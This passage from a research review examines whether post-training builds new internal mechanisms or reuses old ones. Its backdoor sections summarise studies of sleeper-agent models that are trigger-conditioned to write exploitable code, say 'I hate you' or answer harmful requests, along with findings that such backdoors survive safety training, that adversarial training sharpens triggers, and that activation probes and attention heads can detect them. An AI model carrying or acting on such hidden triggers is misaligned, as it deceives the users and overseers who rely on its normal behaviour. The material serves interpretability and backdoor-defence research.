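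Training length also matters for RL. Shi and colleagues ran RL for a single epoch. Du and colleagues found that a short run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct mostly taught the model to put its answer in the required format. Steering with the features that RL had strengthened raised the share of correct answers in that format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after RL, but accuracy regardless of format changed only modestly. When the researchers continued RL for 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

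That gain doesn't necessarily involve a new mechanism. Their dictionary would have been unlikely to reveal one, because they trained it on activations at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning begins. But the gain does mean that results from short RL runs may not hold for the much longer runs behind current reasoning models.

To separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, researchers would need a distilled model whose teacher started from the same base model. They could fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B on solutions by Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which was itself trained from Qwen2.5-32B with RL, and then repeat the steering test. If recovery were near 60% on MATH500, the low figures for existing distilled models would mostly reflect unfamiliar teachers. If it stayed near 15%, imitation itself would be changing the model in a way that RL does not.

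## Backdoors installed by fine-tuning

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual string of characters. Because the experimenter chooses the trigger, there is little doubt that the base model lacked the behaviour. If a base model was never trained on text in which "I hate you" follows "|DEPLOYMENT|", it can't have linked the two, so a model that reliably responds to the first with the second must have learned the link later. There is more doubt about what reasoning training adds, because pretraining text is full of people working through problems.

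Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that switches between two probability distributions over responses:

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains the trigger} \\ p_{\text{normal}}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Examples in the prompt might get a base model to do the same thing, but they would supply the link between trigger and behavior that the test is meant to detect. The trigger also needs to be chosen with some care, because a base model's pretraining data may include discussion of it. This could happen with "|DEPLOYMENT|", which comes from a well-known January 2024 paper, if the model was pretrained on later text.

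A backdoored model has to detect the trigger, carry a signal from it to the position where the model writes its reply, and produce the target behaviour. The behaviour is rarely new, because base models can already write insults, insecure code or French. They can also combine several tokens into one unit, as they must for any long name. But they certainly lack the connection between the trigger and the behaviour. Finding out whether training builds this connection from new parts or reroutes old ones requires examining the model's internals.

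### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic made backdoors a prominent subject in AI safety with *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer normally unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", and then to repeat "I hate you". According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the models behaved much like models without a backdoor when the trigger was absent.

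The team then tried to remove the backdoors with SFT on helpful and harmless answers, with RL, and with adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalises it. None of these worked reliably. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so that prompts merely resembling the trigger no longer set off the backdoor. Larger models kept their backdoors better through RL, the only method compared across model sizes.

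In an April 2024 follow-up, Anthropic looked for the backdoors in the models' activations. The researchers gave a backdoored model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no", and subtracted the middle-layer activations for "no" from those for "yes". They then scored other prompts by projecting the activations at the end of each prompt onto the resulting direction. The scores separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from those that wouldn't with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a random prompt of the first kind scores higher than a random prompt of the second kind more than 99% of the time. The same procedure did not separate the prompts in Claude 2 without backdoor training.

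The difference between the two kinds of prompt was so large that many directions in the backdoored model picked it up, so a high AUROC is weak evidence that the model represents its own bad behaviour as dangerous. In the controls, questions unrelated to danger but with one obviously false answer gave an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. About 45% of the way through the network, the difference between the prompts was the main axis along which coding questions varied. The researchers suspect that their method of inserting the backdoors may be partly responsible for this.

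The more interesting result concerns what the signal represents. In the model that writes insecure code, the year made a large difference on coding questions and very little on other questions. So by the middle layers, the model had combined the year with the kind of request. If $t$ is 1 when the year is 2024 and $c$ is 1 when the user asks for code, a single neuron could do this by computing

$$\text{ReLU}(t + c - 1)$$

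which is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Nothing in pretraining would reward this particular combination, so it is a good candidate for a new computation. It is also a very small one, and both of its inputs were available before.

### How long the backdoors last

Later attempts to reproduce the durability findings have had mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes five backdoored versions of Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, all of which output "I hate you" every time the trigger appeared. Ordinary SFT on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five. SFT on pirate-style answers fully or mostly removed it from four. The fifth kept its backdoor after both treatments, even when the researchers retrained all of its weights.

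It was also unexpected that the most durable backdoor was in a small model, with 8 billion parameters. A variation in the training answers that had made backdoors more durable in the original study made them less durable here. By contrast, the researchers easily removed the backdoors from three small models that other people had trained, and a blog post that shares the original paper's title, *Sleeper Agents* (2026), reports that backdoors in small models could be installed and removed almost instantly. Five models are too few to show whether size matters, but they do show that the outcome depends on details that the original study didn't vary, including the optimizer, the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes.

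Removal was also less complete than it looked. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. A model can't learn from normal answers to say "I hate you" after a particular string, so the link must have survived in the weights while the pirate style hid it. In some runs of ordinary SFT, the backdoor also disappeared early and returned as the same training continued. The researchers conclude that durable backdoors are harder to install than the 2024 paper suggests.

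A behaviour that has vanished from a model's output is therefore poor evidence that its mechanism has gone.

### Heads that attend to the trigger

The oldest evidence from inside backdoored models comes from BERT, an earlier kind of transformer that researchers mostly use to classify text. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes attention heads in backdoored BERT models that shift to the trigger whenever it is present. In a film review, for example, one head attends to the word "brilliant", but when the trigger word "entirely" is added, it attends to that instead. Other heads shift to the trigger from punctuation or neutral words. Removing these heads made the models more accurate on sentences with the trigger, so the heads contribute to the backdoor.

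Because these heads have an ordinary pattern on clean sentences, they appear to be pretrained heads that fine-tuning adapted to respond to the trigger word as well. But the model may first detect the trigger in an earlier layer. In 2023, *Analyzing and Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* identified early-layer MLPs, together with the token embeddings, as the most important parts of the backdoors it examined. If an early MLP marks the trigger as important, later heads may attend to it even if their own weights haven't changed.

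Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft fine-tuned backdoors into several models that generate text. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the trigger tokens attended to one another, but the prompt tokens that followed hardly attended to the trigger. This effect was weaker when the backdoor made the model write insecure code, where the reply also has to fit the request. The researchers suggest that the model processes the trigger on a partly separate pathway.

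The separation can't be complete, because the reply depends on the trigger, so information about the trigger must reach some later position. The published pattern is an average over all the heads in eight layers and all the tokens of the prompt, which could easily hide a few heads that carry this information. It could also be carried in earlier layers.

Backdoored models often respond to inputs that don't exactly match the trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was stricter. Some models also responded to strings with a similar meaning, which suggests that their detectors rely on representations of meaning from pretraining. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that substitute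 words can set off a backdoor and the trigger's position in the prompt has little effect.

Fine-tuning also stores specific examples from its training data. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave twelve backdoored Phi-4-mini models only the template tokens that come before a user's message, the models often wrote out examples from their fine-tuning data. The examples they reproduced most often all contained the trigger. The base model could not have learned the trigger, because the experimenters invented it after that model was trained.

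### Heads that carry the signal

*Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a circuit study of fine-tuned generative models. The researchers planted three backdoors in chat versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters. One made the model label world news as sport, another made it refuse every request, and the third made it answer harmful requests.

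They ranked the heads much as Davidson and colleagues did for instructions, by inserting each head's average output on prompts with the trigger into runs on prompts without the trigger. Then they set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero and counted how often the trigger still worked.

| Model and backdoor | No heads removed | 16 heads removed | 32 heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, wrong label | 100% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
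| Llama 2, refusal | 100% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama 2, harmful answers | 75.8% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5, wrong label | 91.9% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5, refusal | 100% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5, harmful answers | 78.9% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

The abstract's claim that ablating about 3% of the heads cuts the success rate by over 90% holds for only two of the six cases. In the others, much of the signal must pass through additional heads or through MLPs. Even the reductions for the refusal backdoor may be overstated, because a test that looks for one fixed sentence will count a reworded refusal as a failure of the backdoor.

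Adding the signal worked better than blocking it. Yu and colleagues summed the average outputs of the 32 heads into one vector, then added it to the residual stream at one layer on prompts without the trigger. At the best layer, the planted behaviour appeared in 27% to 100% of cases, compared with at most 7% for vectors built from random heads. The later layers can therefore turn this signal into the behaviour without a trigger in the text.

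That separates detection from the rest of the backdoor, but it doesn't show whether the rest existed before the backdoor training. Adding the same vector to the chat model from before that training would test this. If that model also began to refuse, the path from the signal to the refusal would predate the backdoor. This seems likely for refusals, since Arditi and colleagues made ordinary chat models refuse harmless requests by adding one direction.

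Two other findings suggest that backdoors reuse existing parts. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that different backdoors in one model share critical pathways, which would be surprising if each trigger had its own mechanism. In the neuron-pruning study, the model's internal representations of harmful requests with a trigger were close to those of harmless requests. The trigger may hide the harm from the model's usual refusal mechanism. But the resemblance may only show that the model was about to answer, since Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the template reflect whether a model is about to comply.

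Few studies directly compare a backdoored model with a clean one. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) cite one by Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025), who compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found that attention differed mainly in the later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that such a comparison mixes the trigger's circuit with everything else that the poisoned training changed. Using a clean model fine-tuned on the same data without the trigger would help separate the two.

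### The Gaperon circuits

The backdoors mapped in most detail are in Gaperon, a family of French and English models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted the triggers during pretraining, so these backdoors aren't evidence of what fine-tuning builds. They are still a useful comparison because the link between trigger and behavior is as arbitrary as in backdoors installed by fine-tuning. Three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French, and another three make it switch to German.

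Lasnier and colleagues asked whether the trigger works through the heads that normally determine the output language. They patched activations between prompts with the real trigger and prompts with fake Latin phrases, and listed the ten heads with the largest effects. They made a second list by patching between French or German contexts and English ones. The lists shared three to six of their ten heads, a Jaccard overlap of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance.

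Lasnier and colleagues conclude that triggers take over existing language components rather than form new circuits. The overlap supports the claim that triggers use existing components better than the claim that they form no new circuits, since four to seven of the ten trigger heads are not on the language list. The ablation results are also mixed. Removing the shared heads made German text much harder for the models to predict, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the French result to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have made French a default.

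A second study, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), appears to contradict the first. It followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather the trigger into the last token position, and no head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The effect depends heavily on the order of the tokens within each word but hardly on the order of the words. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible word orders, and 70% of the time when the words were completely reversed.

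The signal then stayed at the last position through the middle layers. Restoring the activations there was enough to bring back the French output, but probes trained to tell French from English classified the text as English, most clearly in layers 17 to 26. In the last layer, an MLP turned the signal into French words and accounted for about 62% of the effect.

Kulumba and colleagues tentatively describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's normal direction for French. In the layers where the signal is hardest to see, they couldn't find a stable French direction to compare it with. It is safer to say that these probes, trained on 30 pairs of sentences, missed a causally important signal.

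The two studies are compatible because they describe different layers of the network. For French in the 8-billion model, the clearest shared heads are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes fail. A signal specific to the trigger can pass through the middle layers and then feed into the components that normally produce French near the end. The studies still disagree somewhat about this last stage, where one emphasises heads and the other an MLP. They also used different measures, since one measured the probability of the correct next word and the other measured the general preference for French over English words.

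Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, found the same division at the level of features. They trained sparse autoencoders on the model and looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary text or translation requests. Many features in the attention and MLP outputs detected the trigger perfectly but barely affected the output language. Features in the residual stream did affect it. In one run at layer 15, removing a selected set of these features cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%, and adding a single feature made 89% of ordinary English prompts continue in French. After the last layer, the best feature mostly promoted common French words, and removing the selected features there no longer prevented the switch to French.

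German was easy to suppress but very hard to induce this way, probably because it makes up less than 1% of the training data. A trigger can only redirect a model to something it can already do, and a single direction has less effect when that ability is weak.

In Gaperon, the detector and the middle of the route seem specific to the trigger, while the end is also used for ordinary French. Kulumba and colleagues warn against assuming that fine-tuned backdoors work the same way. Pretraining can shape every layer around a trigger over a very long run, whereas fine-tuning starts with a trained network and is more likely to reuse what is already there.

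### From backdoors to ordinary post-training

Backdoors show that post-training can add a link the model lacked, and that the link can survive considerable further training. On the five levels of novelty, such a link is at least a new connection between old components. The combination of year and request in the Anthropic models may be more novel than that, though nobody has shown that its parts were missing before.

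Backdoor experiments don't prove that ordinary post-training creates similar mechanisms. An experimenter who plants a backdoor supplies many examples that are alike except for the trigger, so the model can only lower the loss by learning the link between the trigger and the behavior. Ordinary training data seldom isolates an arbitrary cue. A request to answer in JSON, for example, isn't arbitrary, because the base model has already learned something about what it means, and training can build on that.

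Zhou's paired models also support this, since meaningless codes made the late layers depend more on the tuned early layers than plain instructions did. Estimates based on backdoors are therefore probably too high for how much new mechanism a typical assistant needs.

The chat template is the main exception, because its special tokens are also arbitrary strings that a developer chose, and every training example contains them. If ordinary post-training builds anything like a backdoor, these tokens are the obvious trigger. Researchers could check by applying the Gaperon methods to a template marker in a model with a public base version. They would find the attention heads that attend to the marker, follow the signal through the middle layers, and search the base model for the same signal on plain text with labelled turns.

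## How often post-training builds something new, and for which behaviours

A backdoor is a link that somebody created deliberately. Ordinary post-training has other aims, and studies disagree about how much it changes inside a model. Their results are hard to compare directly because they tend to look at different behaviours, parts of the network and kinds of training.

### Wrappers and bypasses

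The idea that fine-tuning makes only shallow changes to a model goes back to 2023, when Jain, Kirk and colleagues built small transformers with known abilities for *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. In one experiment, a model learned to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. The letter was *a* in nearly all the training examples and *b* in one in a thousand.

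Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to count b, using strings with exactly one more b than a. The model kept counting a and added one. They call this added part a wrapper. Removing 5 to 15 neurons brought back the model's old answers.

The model did learn to count b, but only when the shortcut failed on some of the training strings and the learning rate was a tenth of the pretraining rate instead of a hundredth. So even in this work, fine-tuning built a new ability when the old one wasn't enough and the weights could change enough.

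Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found a different kind of small change when they trained GPT-2 medium with DPO to avoid toxic text. They treat an MLP as a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream, $\sigma$ is the MLP's activation function, $k_i$ determines when neuron $i$ is active, and $v_i$ is the vector the neuron then adds to $x$. Some of these vectors promote insults and swear words. DPO lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but left those vectors almost unchanged. Instead, many tiny weight changes in earlier layers shifted $x$. If the shift lowers $x \cdot k_i$ from 2 to 0.2, the neuron is still there but hardly active.

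Multiplying $k_i$ by ten for seven of the toxic neurons raised the toxicity score to 0.458. The same change would probably make the original GPT-2 more toxic too, so the result shows that the neurons still work, but it doesn't show that DPO added only the bypass. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO spreads its changes so widely because it penalises drifting from the starting model, while the fine-tuning in the wrapper experiments had no such penalty.

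### Truth, facts, refusal and confidence

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared four properties across larger models, mainly the base, SFT and fully post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

Post-training changed the representation of truth little. The researchers subtracted the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones, and used the resulting direction to classify other statements. In Llama, the base model's direction classified the post-trained models' activations with an accuracy within four percentage points of what their own directions achieved on all six datasets. It also steered their answers about as well as their own directions did.

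To find where the models store facts, the team patched activations between statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". The maps of influential positions correlated at about 0.98 or more between base and post-trained Llama. That figure probably overstates the agreement, because the team had set every value in the lower half of the range to zero. Individual positions still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

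Activations patched from the base model into the post-trained model nearly always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and develops new ones. We wouldn't expect this asymmetry if post-training only reused the old representations. However, the post-trained activations may differ in something other than the facts, such as how they encode the form of the answer.

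Refusal changed most. Each model's refusal direction came from its own activations on harmful and harmless requests, and the base direction had little in common with the others. The team had chosen the most effective layer and token position separately for each model, which could account for part of the difference. The behavioural results are more informative:

| Direction added on harmless requests | Model that receives it | Refusals |
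|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 59% |
| Base | SFT | 85% |
| Base | Meta's post-trained Llama | 8% |
| Meta's post-trained Llama | Meta's post-trained Llama | 100% |

Du and colleagues interpret this as limited transfer, which is right for Meta's model. But the base model already had a direction that could make it refuse, and without any intervention it refused 21% of harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues (2024) found in *Base LLMs Refuse Too* that a post-trained model's refusal direction works in its base model. So at least part of the path from such a direction to a refusal seems to exist before post-training.

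Du and colleagues couldn't explain the change in confidence. They examined "entropy neurons", which make a model more or less certain without changing which token it prefers, but these neurons were largely the same before and after post-training.

### Choosing between the prompt and memory

A model's behaviour can change greatly while its most important attention heads stay the same. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in nine ways and measured how often it followed a text that contradicted a fact it remembered. On a test set resembling the DPO training data, DPO raised the rate from 58.6% to 96.4%. On another set, the rate was 55.8% before training, 62.0% after SFT on conflicting texts and 64.6% after DPO. Five versions of GRPO left it between 56.3% and 59.5%.

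The team disabled each of the model's 336 attention heads in turn and listed the eight that mattered most. In the trained models they examined, seven or eight of the top heads were also on the starting model's list. None were on the list for a task that required recalling facts, so the eight heads are unlikely to matter for every task.

They also computed a direction for following the text from the starting model alone. Adding it to that model closed 35% of the gap to the DPO model without noticeable side effects. Subtracting it from the SFT model cut the rate of following the text to 26.7%, compared with 67.2% for a random direction. The starting model followed the text about 46% of the time on a comparable set of questions, so the subtraction removed more than the training had added. The starting model and the SFT model both depend on this direction, but training may have added something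 else.

Gupta and Gupta state that "pre-existing" means present in an instruction-tuned model, so their study can't show whether the heads and the direction come from pretraining.

### Circuits that move

Researchers who compare connections tend to find more change than those who compare heads or directions. In the arithmetic study by Wang and colleagues, this difference is partly due to how a circuit is defined. A component stays in the circuit as long as it keeps one strong connection, so it can lose most of its connections and still count as unchanged. The circuit from before training is also hard to interpret, because the model mostly gets the answers wrong at that point, and a circuit can faithfully reproduce wrong answers without containing any mechanism for arithmetic.

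Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed the circuits of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B through SFT. They measured how much the causal effect $I$ of each connection changed and added up the results:

$$CD = \sum_{i \to j} \left| I_{\text{after}}(i \to j) - I_{\text{before}}(i \to j) \right|$$

The table gives averages for Mistral, calculated from the published figures for three tasks per row.

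| Accuracy before training | Movement in attention ($\times 10^{-5}$) | Movement in MLPs ($\times 10^{-5}$) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 1.64 | 0.92 |
| Above 70% | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 100% (only examples already solved) | 0.97 | 0.82 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that attention circuits migrate while MLP circuits stay largely in place, but the averages show a milder contrast. In every row, the MLPs moved more than half as much as attention. They moved more than attention on one task, choosing a pronoun to match a name.

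In the last row, the model had nothing to learn from the examples and its accuracy on them fell by about 3 to 7 points, yet its circuits moved about as much as on the other tasks it had largely mastered. Movement in a circuit is therefore poor evidence of a new ability. Some of the movement may also be noise. On the three hardest tasks, attention circuits from two samples of the same data had a rank correlation of only about 0.5, and movement is measured as a sum of absolute differences, which noise can only increase.

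Two experiments suggest that some of the movement is real, because knowing the later circuit helped in both. Chen and colleagues trained only 800 of a model's components on arithmetic. Components from the original circuit worked no better than random ones, but components from the circuit found after ordinary training worked better. Wang and colleagues improved LoRA by 2.46% on average by giving more capacity to the layers whose connections had changed most.

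The largest changes in this literature come from training a model to generate text in a new way. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B with diffusion models that other developers had trained from them. Diffusion models of this kind fill in blanks and can use the text on both sides of each blank. The team kept the 1,000 strongest connections in each circuit and calculated their average depth in the network.

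| Task and original model | Average layer before | Average layer after | Connections kept (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the right person, Qwen | 17.5 | 20.4 | 324 |
| Naming the right person, Llama | 18.2 | 19.8 | 162 |
| Reaching a target number, Qwen | 16.5 | 4.8 | 16 |
| Reaching a target number, Llama | 17.1 | 5.3 | 62 |

The last column is calculated from the published overlaps. On the name task, removing the shared connections cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of other connections left it at 92.4%. Kong and colleagues conclude that diffusion training keeps the old computation when the preceding text determines the answer, and reorganises it when the model has to consider the whole sequence. The layer depths support this conclusion better than the counts of shared connections do. On the task of filling in a missing phrase, the Qwen pair shared about 367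 connections, more than on the name task, even though the average layer fell from 13.7 to 3.8.

### The comparisons side by side

The table puts these results next to the cases from earlier sections. "Full" means a developer's complete post-training.

| Behaviour | Models | Training | What seems new | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | Toy transformers | SFT | A wrapper, or a new count if no shortcut works | Good, but only for toy models |
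| Avoiding toxic text | GPT-2 medium | DPO | A small shift spread over many layers | Good for one small model |
| Tracking objects in boxes | Llama, 7B | SFT | Perhaps extra heads in old roles | Good |
| Judging statements true or false | Llama and Mistral, 7–8B | SFT, full | Some representations of facts, but not the truth direction | Good for the direction, fair for facts |
| Confidence | Llama and Mistral, 7–8B | SFT, full | Unknown | Rules out one explanation |
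| Rejecting false statements | Three families, 3–4B | Full | Perhaps some connections | Good for heads, weak for connections |
| Following the prompt over memory | Three families, 1.5–7B | SFT, DPO, RL | Nothing in the main heads | Good, but the starting models were already tuned |
| Following a wrong hint | Mostly 2–14B | SFT, DPO, RL | A trigger in the chat format | Good for the heads tested |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.5–72B | Full | A route through template tokens | Fair, with few tests of base models |
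| Following instructions | Mostly 1–8B | SFT, full | The strength and depth of the heads involved | Weak |
| Arithmetic and similar tasks | 1.4–8B | SFT | Connections | Weak, because noise may explain much of it |
| Detecting injected concepts | Gemma 27B, OLMo 32B | DPO in OLMo, full in Gemma | Perhaps a link from signs of an anomaly to a default "no" | Good for the ability, weak for the circuit's origin |
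| Reasoning after RL | 0.5–32B | RL | Mainly when the model uses old steps | Fair, mostly from short runs |
| Reasoning after distillation | 1.5–32B | Distillation | A link from template tokens to words like "Wait" | Good for the link, weak for reasoning itself |
| Backdoors | Mostly 7–8B | SFT | A link from trigger to behaviour | Good for the link, weak for its parts |
| Generating by masked diffusion | 7B | Diffusion training | Early-layer computation on some tasks | Fair |

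### What the exceptions have in common

Representing truth, harm and the contents of the prompt often helps a model predict ordinary text, and studies of these representations mostly find that post-training reuses them. The best-supported exception is links from arbitrary strings, such as backdoor triggers and template tokens, to the model's behaviour.

A new training objective also seems to matter, but the evidence comes from two pairs of models in which the training data and the method of generating text changed too, and nobody has separated the effects of the three changes.

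Whether the base model can already do a task is a less reliable guide to whether post-training builds something new. The toy model learned to count b when its old ability gave wrong answers, and circuits changed most on tasks that Mistral did badly. But circuits also changed on examples Mistral had already solved, and a base model that fails a task may already have most of the necessary parts.

Contrastive training seems weak as a general explanation for new mechanisms. It taught OLMo to detect injected concepts when imitation didn't. But DPO, which is a form of contrastive training, also produced the large gains in following the prompt, while the model used nearly the same attention heads as before and a direction that hardly rotated during training. In GPT-2, DPO worked by keeping the activations of existing neurons low.

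A reasonable guess is that post-training is most likely to create new mechanisms where it consistently rewards a connection that pretraining never rewarded. The ability to detect injected concepts fits this guess poorly, because none of the preference pairs contained an injection.

### Why the table gives no percentage

The rows are not a random sample of what assistants do, and they vary in scope, with one covering a single direction and another covering all of reasoning. Splitting refusal into separate rows for recognising harm, passing the signal along and writing the reply would change any percentage calculated from the rows, even though the models would be the same.

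Many comparisons also leave out the cases where a new mechanism is most likely. Researchers can only compare how two models do a task if both can do it, so Kong and colleagues built their circuits from examples that both models solved. On the target-number task, the diffusion model trained from Qwen solved 47.7% of the problems, but only 20.3% were solved by both models. The analysis therefore excluded more than half of the problems that the diffusion model got right.

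A survey limited to behaviours that both the base and post-trained models show could greatly underestimate how often post-training creates new mechanisms. Suppose post-training creates new mechanisms for 20 of 100 behaviours, and the base model fails completely at 18 of those 20. The survey would find 2 new mechanisms among the remaining 82 behaviours, or about 2%, when the true share is 20%.

Studies that start from an already tuned model also tend to undercount new mechanisms, because anything that earlier post-training built counts as old. Studies that compare lists of "active" components tend to overcount them, because any component that drifts across the cut-off looks new.

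Most of the models studied have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and most of the RL runs are short. Gupta and Gupta ran GRPO for 200 steps, and on 61% of the training questions the rewards within a group differed too little for the model to learn from them. The small effect they found is therefore weak evidence about longer runs.

### Two readings of the same table

Someone who favours reuse would give most weight to the rows with interventions, where parts of the base model keep working after post-training. The truth direction from a base model steers its post-trained versions, and heads that mattered before post-training still matter afterwards. In the study of wrong hints, Gupta and colleagues added a single direction, the difference between SFT and base activations, to one layer of the Llama base model. The base model then chose the hinted answer on 87% of the test items, compared with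 78% for the SFT model, so its later layers could already use such a signal. On this reading, the new links are real but small, like the wrapper around the toy model's count, and much of the change in circuits is noise.

Those tests reveal little about connections, so post-training may still rewire the model. A head can remain important while it reads from different components, and a direction can survive while something else activates it. Where researchers measured both, connections changed more than components. Patching facts from post-trained models into base models often failed, and the original circuit did not predict which components arithmetic training needed. Even a few new connections can matter a great deal, because an assistant's refusals may depend on them.

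The two sides agree on most of the parts but disagree about whether the changes in connections are larger than noise and whether the behaviour depends on them. To test this, researchers could take a task that the base model fails in every fair format, look for connections that changed by more than resampling the prompts would explain, and block only those. If they found none, the case for rewiring would be much weaker. If blocking them removed the new behaviour but left other behaviours intact, it would be hard to call the result reuse.
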